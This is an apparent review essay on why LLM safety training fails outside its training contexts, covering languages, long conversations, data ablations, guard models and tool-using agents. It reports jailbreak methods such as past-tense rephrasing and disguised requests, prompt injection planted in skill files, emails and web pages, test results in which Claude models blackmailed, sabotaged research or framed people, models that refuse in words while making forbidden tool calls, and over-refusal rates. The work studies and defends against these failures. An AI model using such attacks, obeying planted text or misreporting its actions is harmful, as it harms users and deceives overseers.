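Detectors of harmful intent can rely on cue words too. *The Illusion of Intent* (ICML 2026) examines linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity. Developers use them to detect malicious requests, and some researchers take their high scores as evidence that the model represents the sender's intent. The study's probes scored a perfect AUROC of 1.0, but the score fell below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words.

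That score is far worse than guessing, and reversing the probe's output would have produced a score above 0.90. The two groups must still have differed after the words were removed, perhaps in their other vocabulary or in traces left by the deletion. The result is strong evidence that the probe relied on particular words, but it doesn't show that the model's internal activity contained no information about intent.

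The study's other test exposed further weaknesses in ordinary probes by using harmless and malicious prompts with the same vocabulary but different aims. This comparison is a useful control when looking for a harmfulness signal inside a model. If the signal also appears for harmless prompts with the same words, it may be tracking vocabulary. That still would not explain why the model refuses, because the model may not use the same information as a probe trained on its activity.

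### Languages with weaker safety training

Translating a request provides a matched test, since the aim and most of the content can stay the same, but the evidence covers languages very unevenly. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers from June 2021 to June 2025. The papers' datasets included 111 languages, but some appeared only once, while Chinese appeared 22 times and French 19 times. Nearly 90% of the datasets included at least one language from the group with the most digital resources, and only 7.7% included a language with virtually no digital resources.

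Only 30% of the datasets explicitly included adversarial examples, so there is even less evidence on disguised requests outside English. Many of the studies relied on automatic translation without human checks. A mistranslation can change the aim of a request or make it meaningless, and a tester who doesn't speak the language may mistake the useless answer for a safe one.

Weak language ability can affect compliance in either direction. A model that can't write a usable answer in some language will have a low rate there, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with Base64. A model that can do the task but misses a hint about its purpose will have a high one. To isolate the effect of safety training, a tester can compare a model with a copy that has lost its tendency to refuse:

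safety gain = unsafe answers from the copy − unsafe answers from the original model,

with both measured as percentages of the same requests in the same language. If the copy gives few unsafe answers in Thai, the original model's low rate in Thai may come from poor Thai. If the copy gives many and the original few, safety training probably made the difference.

A rough calculation from the RefusEU results puts the safety gain for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at about 25 points in Slovenian. The gain in English was almost 60 points, more than twice as large, if the copy's English compliance rate was close to its average across the 12 languages. The copy complied about as often in Slovenian as it did on average, so weak Slovenian is unlikely to explain the smaller gain.

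Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used this comparison on four larger models: Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They measured the safety gain in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, using human-translated harmful requests. They also measured what they call safety cost, which is how often a judge finds the copy's answer to a harmless but sensitive-sounding prompt more helpful than the original model's. This measure captures both refusals and answers that leave out useful detail.

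Most of the non-English results showed a smaller drop in harmful answers than in English and a larger loss of help with harmless questions. A coverage gap could cause both problems, because a model trained on few examples in a language may not learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in that language. Making the model refuse more readily could reduce harmful answers but would probably also make it less helpful with harmless questions.

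An average across models would hide differences between them. For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, safety gains were fairly similar across languages, but the side effects of safety training were larger outside English. Qwen3 had small side effects in some languages mainly because its safety training had little effect there. Of the five non-English languages, Llama 3.3 officially supports only Thai, where both its safety gain and its side effects were slightly larger than in English. This fits the idea that deliberate support improves safety in a language, but one language in one model is weak evidence.

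Yoon and colleagues removed a single direction associated with refusal from each model's internal activity. Their method assumes that this removes refusals equally well in every language. If some Korean refusals survived, the altered copy would give fewer unsafe answers and the gain in Korean would look too small. The researchers tested ordinary tasks to see whether the removal had damaged some languages more than others, and repeated the safety training on matched models. Their harmless prompts are also automatic translations, and a prompt that sounds alarming in English because of a double meaning may not in Arabic.

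### When the conversation gets long

Writing a matching short version of a long conversation is harder than translating a request. In the letting agency example, the earlier turns reveal the user's aim, so deleting them leaves a harmless request to send a letter to flat 4. The tester can instead put everything the conversation revealed into one message and compare the two answers. To study length alone, the tester can place the same direct request after zero, ten or a hundred harmless messages on another subject. Earlier bad answers from the model may make later ones more likely, so conversations that contain them need a separate comparison.

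OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) is the clearest statement from a developer that safety can weaken as a conversation grows. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training might "degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules after many more messages. OpenAI gave no failure rates and did not attribute the problem to a shortage of long conversations in the training data. Such a shortage could cause it, but so could the model's tendency to match the earlier parts of a conversation.

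OpenAI's early tests for GPT-5.1 also could not separate the effects of conversation length, earlier bad replies and subject difficulty. According to OpenAI, the test conversations were typically very long and included undesired replies from past models. They were still useful for finding failures.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the versions of ChatGPT's default model from 15 August and 3 October 2025. The share of answers that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92% on more than 1,000 hard mental health conversations. OpenAI also tested long conversations that asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable as these conversations grew longer. That figure depends on OpenAI's definition of a good answer, and clinicians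 who rated answers about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced a test with simulated users. Instead of presenting a fixed transcript, another model plays a realistic but adversarial user and reacts to what the tested model writes. The conversation can therefore develop differently each time. The table gives the share of the tested model's messages that stayed within policy, as reported in April 2026 for the Thinking models and in May for the Instant models. (GPT-5.5 without a suffix belongs to the first group.)

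| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

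Scores improved greatly after GPT-5.1, but self-harm remained the weakest category for the newest models. The share of messages that broke policy in the self-harm test rose from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

Small differences in the table may not mean much. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 92.0% for self-harm in the March card and 97.6% in the May one, a 5.6-point difference that is larger than most of the changes between recent models. OpenAI warns that results vary between runs and that it compares new models with the latest versions of old ones. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on self-harm, but online trials showed no matching increase in bad answers, and OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity.

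The scores are calculated per message, so they don't measure how many conversations contained a failure. If each conversation contained 20 messages from GPT-5.5, a failure rate of 6.3% would mean an average of 1.26 failures per conversation. Those failures could all occur in 6.3% of the conversations, or every conversation could contain at least one. A failure rate for each position in the conversation would help show whether safety weakens with length. The overall average can't show this, because it can be the same for a model that fails only in the last few messages and one that fails at random.

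OpenAI's system cards also report self-harm scores on its standard hard prompts, where it grades only the final answer. All four Thinking models did 0.6 to 2.2 points worse with simulated users than on these prompts, while all four Instant models did 0.6 to 4.0 points better. The models therefore did not do consistently worse in extended conversations. But OpenAI chose the standard prompts for their difficulty, so they could easily be harder than the early messages of a simulated conversation. Testing the same requests in both formats would give a fairer comparison.

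Later training has dealt more directly with harmful aims that emerge over several messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to use earlier warning signs when it interprets a later request that looks ordinary. In tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so if the 50% improvement is relative, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

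Some aims become clear only across separate conversations, so OpenAI gives the model short notes about earlier safety concerns. Training and the notes together improved safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Because the gains reflect both, they are weaker evidence about the training data. OpenAI limited this work to self-harm and harm to others, and said it might later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. A model that has learned to notice growing distress may still miss a fraud that emerges gradually through routine letters to tenants.

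## Retraining with different data to see whether a gap causes failure

A matched test can show that a model complies more often in one context than in another, but not why. Suppose a model declines to forge a council letter when asked outright but writes one in the middle of a working session, and its training data contain hardly any working sessions. The lack of examples is an obvious possible cause. But the session also adds pressure to finish the job, which might lead the model to comply however many such sessions it had trained on. Some of its general training data may also have weakened its refusals. Comparing released models doesn't identify the cause, because they differ in much besides their safety data.

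A data ablation tests more directly whether a gap in the training data causes failure. A researcher trains otherwise identical copies of a model with and without examples from one context, then compares how often the copies comply with harmful requests.

### What has to stay the same

In the letting agency example, a researcher could train one copy of the model on 10,000 direct requests, and a second on 8,000 of those requests plus 2,000 working sessions involving the same kinds of harm. Both copies get the same number of examples, so an improvement can't come simply from having more safety data. The second copy is trained on fewer direct requests, so the researcher also has to test how it handles those. A test in a context absent from both training sets, such as long conversations without tools, would show whether the second copy had learned something general or only how to handle working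 sessions.

Experiments that remove data also need a control. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traced unsafe behaviour to particular training examples and removed them. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, compliance under one attack fell from 47.7% to 37.0%. Removing examples at random raised it to 52.0%, so the improvement did not come from having less data.

The copies should also start from the same pretrained model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much this matters. They took 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 mixtures of data, with three separate runs per mixture, and safety-trained two copies of each on the same examples in a different order. They recorded how often each of the 150 models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For two models from the same pretraining run, these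 rates had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, not much higher than the 0.779 for models pretrained on different data.

If the copies in an ablation came from different pretraining runs, differences between those runs could look like an effect of the safety data. A single model's average rate typically lay 3.44 percentage points from the average for its pretraining data, so a gap of two or three points between single models means little. A result from one pretrained model may also not hold for another. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was still the most effective in 67% of comparisons when the safety training was reordered, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run.

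Finally, the researcher has to check that the held-out context is absent from the training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, used a language model to search their training data for features that were supposed to appear only in the tests. It usually flagged them in less than 1% of the conversations, and most of those matches were false positives. They could not rule out such material in the pretraining data. Most ablations have the same limitation, because they test only what fine-tuning adds.

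### Direct and disguised requests in WildJailbreak

The ablation in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) uses a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which is now very old, but it is still useful because it varies direct and disguised requests separately. The researchers started with 300,000 general examples, after filtering out refusals, and added different parts of WildJailbreak, which has harmful and harmless versions of both kinds of request. They tested direct requests with HarmBench and disguised ones with 2,000 new prompts from WildJailbreak's own generator. They also used DAN, an outside collection of jailbreaks written by people. The first three columns below show harmful compliance rates, and the last shows the share of harmless disguised requests that the model refused.

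| Safety data added | Direct requests | Disguised requests | Outside jailbreaks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public datasets | 66.0% | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| Direct, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Disguised, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
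| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on direct requests nearly eliminated failures on direct requests, but the model still complied with 57.5% of disguised ones. Adding disguised requests to the training data reduced that to 1.7%, so the lack of disguised examples was a major cause of this model's failures. Disguised examples also transferred much better than direct ones. They removed about 65% of the failures on direct requests, whereas direct examples removed only 19% of the failures on disguised requests. This may be because a model trained on disguised requests has to find a harmful aim among other material, and a direct request is an easy case of the same task.

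The full mix contained 50,000 examples of each part, so the partial mixes may have been smaller if the researchers left out parts without replacing them. But the direct and disguised mixes would still have been equal in size, so quantity can't explain why the model trained on each did much worse on the kind of request its mix lacked.

The fall from 57.5% to 1.7% overstates the benefit, because the test prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts. On the outside jailbreaks, compliance fell from 43.7% to 14.0%, a reduction of about two thirds rather than 97%. Even this test may not be fully independent, since WildJailbreak's tactics come from chat logs, and people paste well-known jailbreaks into chatbots. The benefit was smaller on JailbreakTrigger, another outside test, which uses simple templates. The refusal rate there was 79.8% after training on the direct parts and 86.8%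 after training on all four parts.

Including harmless disguised requests in the training data reduced compliance with outside jailbreaks. The model trained on the full mix complied with 16.0% of them, compared with 44.3% for the model trained only on harmful disguised requests. The harmful-only model also refused more than half of the harmless disguised requests, probably because it had learned to recognise the generator's style and refuse whatever was written in it. It still did better than the full mix on the in-house test for harmful requests, with 1.0% compliance, so a developer who looked only at that test would have chosen the worse dataset.

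The older public datasets, which included HH-RLHF and Safe RLHF, suggest that covering a context doesn't help if the responses are poor. Training on them led to more compliance with direct harmful requests than using no safety data. The researchers suspect that many of the preferred responses were not good enough to imitate, as Chehbouni and colleagues found in HH-RLHF. The datasets also included DAN prompts, so the 27.3% on outside jailbreaks is not evidence of transfer.

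Liu and colleagues argue that more varied data may have limited impact because refusals are so alike. The WildJailbreak results count against a strong version of this claim, because adding the disguised requests to the training data steeply reduced compliance even though they were paired with the same refusals as the direct requests.

### Adding past-tense requests

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a much simpler change of wording. They had a model rephrase 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 attempts per request, and counted a request as a failure if any attempt drew an unsafe answer. GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 1% to 88%, or to 57% with a single attempt per request.

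They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They kept the number of refusals constant and varied how many ordinary conversations they mixed in.

| Refusals as a share of the fine-tuning data | Harmful compliance, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
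| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The training carried over to harmful aims that the model had not seen in the past tense, so a few hundred examples were enough to cover this context. But the experiment lacks a control model trained on 394 refusals of direct requests, so some of the improvement could have come from the model becoming more likely to refuse any request. This is a serious concern for the three mixes with the most refusals, where over-refusal reached 22% or more, but less so for the 2% mix, where compliance fell by 50 points and over-refusal rose by only three.

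Andriushchenko and Flammarion believe the original failures occurred because past-tense requests were unlike the refusal examples in the models' training. They had not seen that training data, and their own results suggest another possibility. When they tested OpenAI's o1 models, the summaries of the models' reasoning mentioned that a request might be harmful, but the models often answered anyway because it was phrased as history. In those cases, the models misjudged whether the historical framing made an answer acceptable. Retraining on new examples can correct either problem, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right. The training results also cover only the past tense, so they don't show whether the model became safer in other contexts.

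### Why small datasets can work

Many small safety datasets work well, which suggests that not every context needs its own examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that a few hundred safety demonstrations, 3% of the fine-tuning data, substantially improved the safety of early LLaMA models. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on 2,000 examples, 200 of them about safety. The four models in their main safety comparison complied with at most 10% of harmful requests, and the two largest with at most 4%. But both tests behind these compliance rates consist of direct requests, like the training examples, so the results don't show how the models would handle disguised ones.

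Other small datasets do work on disguised requests, but they were drawn from larger, varied collections. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that 500 examples performed comparably to their full dataset of about 80,000. They drew the 500 at random, and 28% of the full dataset is disguised harmful requests, so the sample would contain about 140. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), 700 selected examples made reasoning models about as safe as 40,000 did, but all 40,000 came from WildJailbreak and included both direct and disguised requests. These results show that a few examples of a context may be enough, but they don't show that a context can be left out.

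The responses can matter more than the number of prompts. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,000 harmful requests from 18 sources with reasoning about a written safety policy. Training reasoning models on this data reduced unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 41.6% to 6.4% for the largest model, which had 32 billion parameters, and from 50.0% to 12.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model. When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the same prompts without the reasoning in the responses, 33.6% of its answers were unsafe. An ordinary Llama 3.1 model without built-in reasoning showed the opposite effect, giving 12.8% unsafe answers after training with the reasoning and 0.4% after training without it. Some of the 18 sources put requests into templates, so the dataset may have included a few disguised requests.

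The most informative experiments for this question leave disguised requests out of the training data. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained on a small set of plainly worded harmful prompts with safety reasoning. The model resisted several kinds of attack absent from its training data, including past-tense requests, so past-tense requests did not need their own examples in this case. But the model was less robust on WildJailbreak. Training on a larger set of safety reasoning gave similar results there, and the researchers concluded that training needs to include adversarial prompts.

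Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, found even less transfer to WildJailbreak. They trained three reasoning models on 2,500 openly harmful requests and 2,500 harmless but sensitive ones, with no jailbreaks. They also trained copies on 72,000 trap questions, which have misleading premises and are mostly unrelated to safety. One example is whether staying up late makes life longer because it gives a person more waking hours. The table shows the share of WildJailbreak answers that a judge labelled unsafe or controversial.

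| Training added | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| Safety examples | 83% | 74% | 65% |
| Trap questions | 72% | 64% | 47% |
| Trap questions, then safety examples | 73% | 53% | 41% |

On disguised requests, the trap questions helped all three models more than the safety examples did. A developer may therefore be able to reduce failures in a missing context without training on harmful requests from that context. But the comparison is not a clean ablation, because there were many more trap questions than safety examples, about 1% of the trap questions concerned safety, the training method was different, and each model had only one run per setting.

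The researchers also examined the models' written reasoning after safety training. Models first trained on trap questions were no better at working out what a disguised prompt asked for, but they were about 15 percentage points more likely to apply a safety rule before planning a harmful answer. Models not trained on trap questions often understood the request, so they mainly lacked the habit of acting on that understanding.

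The first model in the table is also the 7-billion-parameter model in the STAR-1 experiment, where its starting rate on WildJailbreak was 50%, not 83%. The two groups used different judges, and Wang, Xu and colleagues also counted controversial answers, so the results aren't directly comparable.

The results of reinforcement learning also depend on which prompts are included. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), a model trained only on harmful prompts soon earned nearly the maximum reward, but its responses became very short and it began to refuse harmless requests. Adding harmless and ambiguous prompts, with a separate reward for helpfulness, gave a better balance between safety and helpfulness. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that about 1,000 safety examples were enough for strong results, but that harmless examples were crucial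 to limit over-refusal.

None of these experiments uses a model close to the current frontier. The experiments with 70-billion-parameter models tested only direct requests, and those that left jailbreaks out of the training data used much smaller models. A larger model might need fewer examples from each context, or it might have more ways to fail because it can interpret disguised requests that a smaller model can't.

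### Mixed results from guard models

Guard models, which label conversations safe or unsafe, can also do well with little data. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a guard model trained on 500 random examples with written reasoning came within 3% of one trained on the full dataset. As with the small datasets for assistants, the sample came from the whole collection, so the experiment tests the amount of data more than the range of contexts.

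Feng and colleagues trained a guard model, built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on about 85,000 conversations with prompts from HH-RLHF. With its threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, the model detected 90.8% of familiar unsafe ones, but an average of 38.8% across seven unfamiliar kinds of failure. The rate was 46.3% for jailbreaks and almost zero for insecure code and for lies about failed function calls.

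They then added some of the unfamiliar kinds to the training data. This can help because an added kind resembles the one being tested, or because the guard learns something more general from the variety. To tell these effects apart, they trained seven specialist guards, each with one extra kind of failure. For each kind, they counted the conversations caught by at least one of the six specialists that had not trained on it. They compared this count with the number caught by a single guard trained on all six other kinds together. The single guard did much better on scheming and on hidden tool use, but about the same on most of the others.

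Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the single guard, because each of the six specialists could wrongly flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, or up to 6% together, while the single guard was limited to 1%. Varied data may therefore have helped more than the results suggest.

These results may not carry over to assistants. A guard model checks the finished answer, where harm is often easier to recognise than in the request, while an assistant has to produce the answer. A guard model also doesn't have to be helpful, so testing one can't show whether more examples would overcome the pressure on an assistant to complete a task. Of the seven kinds of failure, only jailbreaks closely match the problem of harmful requests from users, because most of the others concern the assistant's own conduct, such as flattery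 or deception.

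## When safety training is chat and the model works with tools

The retraining experiments on refusal measured almost entirely what models wrote. A model with tools can also do harm through its actions, but chat-only safety data contain no examples of declining to act.

### What changes when a model acts

In the letting agency example, the assistant could write a polite refusal and still send the forged letter, because its text and its call to the email tool are separate outputs. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes unsafe advice, harmful tool calls that are blocked, and harmful tool calls that change the outside world. A test that grades only text can detect only the first.

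Harmful instructions can also come from material the agent reads rather than from the user. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 120 cases in which a user gives an agent ordinary office work and an attacker has planted text in the material it reads, then ran five models in the same agent software. On average, the attacks succeeded in 75.5% of cases when the planted text was in a skill file, which holds standing procedures for the agent, 60.5% when it was in an email, and 43% when it was on a web page. In a comparison of three web pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the planted text against other sources when it was phrased as a command but accepted it when it was phrased as a statement of fact. Because the users in these cases are innocent, the rates don't measure compliance with harmful users, but they show that an agent must judge who is giving an instruction, which a model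 can't learn from one-message chat examples.

A harmful task can also consist of steps that each look routine. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) shows a Mistral model carrying out an attack that floods a website with traffic. The model searches for a script, downloads it, installs the software it needs and runs it. Programmers ask assistants to do these things every day, so a reviewer who saw one step at a time might find nothing wrong.

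### Anthropic's attempts to repair the gap

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) describes in detail what happened when the company's safety data lacked tool use. Anthropic had placed Claude 4 models in fictional situations where they could act on their own and had a motive to misbehave, and measured how often they blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues think the models misbehaved largely because their safety training was almost entirely chat-based, which left them to fall back on patterns from pretraining.

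On their account, a model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves like an AI character in science fiction. Two results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct significantly, although the stories did not target the situations in the tests.

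The researchers first tried training the model on close imitations of the tests, then on a very different dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. The assistant answers in ordinary chat, has no tools, and faces no dilemma itself.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 22% |
| Imitations of the tests, good conduct only | About 30 million | 15% |
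| Imitations, with ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Ethical advice in chat | 3 million | About 1% |
| Ethical advice, without the final rewriting of responses | — | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of imitations, and the model trained on advice did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. So chat data can improve behaviour with tools. But the advice barely helped without a step in which Claude reviewed each conversation against the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the response. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%.

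Training on imitations of the test also makes the test a poorer measure of the original problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such imitations and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with Sonnet 4.

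In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues changed the context of harmful requests. The original reinforcement learning prompts covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or jailbreak with a short system prompt or none. The researchers kept the users' messages and added tool definitions and more complex system prompts, some of which were meant to describe circumstances where helping would be acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request. Mixing these prompts into training made the model improve faster on the misconduct tests.

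*Teaching Claude Why* says in its introduction that this training "substantially reduced" misconduct, but in its results section calls the improvement "small but significant". The second description fits the experiment better, because the researchers report a difference in how quickly the model improved. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the result doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

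All these tests measure whether the model resists a temptation to misbehave, not whether it refuses a person who asks for help with something harmful. The results therefore apply to harmful requests only by analogy. Even the experiment that trained on harmful requests used these misconduct tests to measure the benefit.

### Early tests of harmful requests

*AgentHarm* (2024) introduced a test of harmful requests that take several tool calls to fulfil. It has 176 harmful tasks in 11 categories, and each task has a harmless counterpart. A model earns points for completing the steps of a task, so among models that comply, the more capable ones score higher. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Mistral Large 2 reached a harm score of 82.2% without a jailbreak.

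Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini refused 18.2% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks and an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 9.1%, although both refused nearly 90% or more of the requests in AdvBench. Claude 3.5 Haiku, from the same period, refused 86.4% of the AgentHarm tasks. The comparison with AdvBench overstates the effect of tools, because AdvBench contains different requests, many of them with the cue words that make refusal easier.

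The survey reports a closer comparison, in which GPT-4o complied with 12% of one set of harmful requests in chat, 74% when it controlled a browser, and 100% when testers combined several attacks. These models are now old, but the results gave later researchers a reason to compare chat and tool use more carefully.

### The same request in chat and with tools

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) came close to a matched test. It kept the wording of AgentHarm's requests and changed the instructions and tools around them. The table shows how often eight open models refused harmful requests in three of the settings.

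| Model | Chat, no tools | Tools visible, answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

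Refusal rates fell in all eight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points between the first and last settings. Showing the models the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the drop, even though the instructions still asked for a prose answer. A system prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools had little effect. Refusal rates in chat also did not reliably predict refusal rates with tools. The two Qwen models refused almost equally often in chat, but the larger one refused far less often when told to act.

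The scoring changed along with the setting, which may have distorted the measured drop. A judge model graded the answers in chat, while a program checked for the relevant tool calls in the tool settings. A model that tried to comply but made the wrong call might have been counted as refusing. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so the results may not hold for models that use them.

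An internal harmfulness signal learned from chat still separated harmful from harmless requests when the models had tools, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91. But the signal had to be stronger than in chat before the models refused. The difference in refusals was largest for the requests with the weakest signal, which the models usually refused in chat but often carried out with tools. This pattern could come from safety training that taught refusal only in chat, or from an instruction to act that competes with safety. Rodríguez and colleagues say they can't tell which stage of training caused it.

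In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law in both chat and tool versions. They then measured how often a model that had refused a request in chat made an unsafe tool call for the matching request. Five open models did so for 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused.

This measure counts requests where the model's behavior became unsafe with tools but leaves out those that it answered in chat and did not act on with tools. The overall rates are less one-sided.

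| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Chat refusals with an unsafe call in the matching tool version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

In three of the five models, unsafe tool calls were less common than non-refusals in chat. This doesn't show that those models are safer with tools, because a chat answer can be harmless without being a refusal, and a model that makes no call can still write something harmful. A model may also have a low rate of unsafe calls because it uses tools less often in general. Command R called a tool for 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe, but it also called a tool for 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

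Gupta and colleagues changed the wording as well as the tools, since the tool versions of the requests named specific tools and the chat versions mentioned none. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt reduced the share of chat refusals whose tool version led to unsafe behavior from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

The gap is smaller for newer models in a test where the harm is still a written answer. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests with pictures, such as a photograph of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. The models could use tools to zoom in, read text, label objects or run code. Failures to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points when tools were available. The rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4.

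The researchers suspect that the original request loses influence as tool results accumulate. When they repeated the request and picture just before the final answer, all the models refused more often. Runs with more tool calls also had more failures, but this is weaker evidence, because a model that refuses doesn't need to keep examining the picture. As a control, the researchers replaced the zoom tool with one that returned the original image. The failure rate hardly changed (34.2% and 34.0%), so the extra detail from zooming was probably not the cause.

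### When a refusal comes with the forbidden action

A model can refuse in writing and still make a forbidden tool call in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with imitation tools for tasks such as looking up patient records. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, 219 runs contained both a written refusal and a forbidden call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals came with a forbidden call.

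Cartagena and Teixeira graded only the final message, after all the tool calls had finished. In some of these runs, the model may have opened the records, realised they were sensitive and declined to pass them on to the user. It would still have opened records it should have left alone. The study shows a mismatch between what the model said and what it did, but it has no chat-only setting, so it does not measure how much tools changed the refusal rate.

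The results also show that a model can appear safe because it avoids using tools. Under a neutral system prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. In runs where a model used at least one tool, all six avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Most of Claude's advantage came from the 74% of runs in which it used no tools. The letting agency's assistant would be safe in this sense if it never opened the tenants' files, but it wouldn't be much use.

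### Whether text refusals carry over to tool calls

These comparisons show that models behave differently in chat and with tools, but they don't show whether training on more chat refusals would reduce harmful tool use. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested this by retraining models. They first gave seven small open models harmful requests with a link to a relevant web page and recorded whether each model called a tool to fetch the page. They then trained models to refuse the same kinds of request in plain text. Harmful calls became less common in three of the retrained versions that still used the tool for harmless requests.

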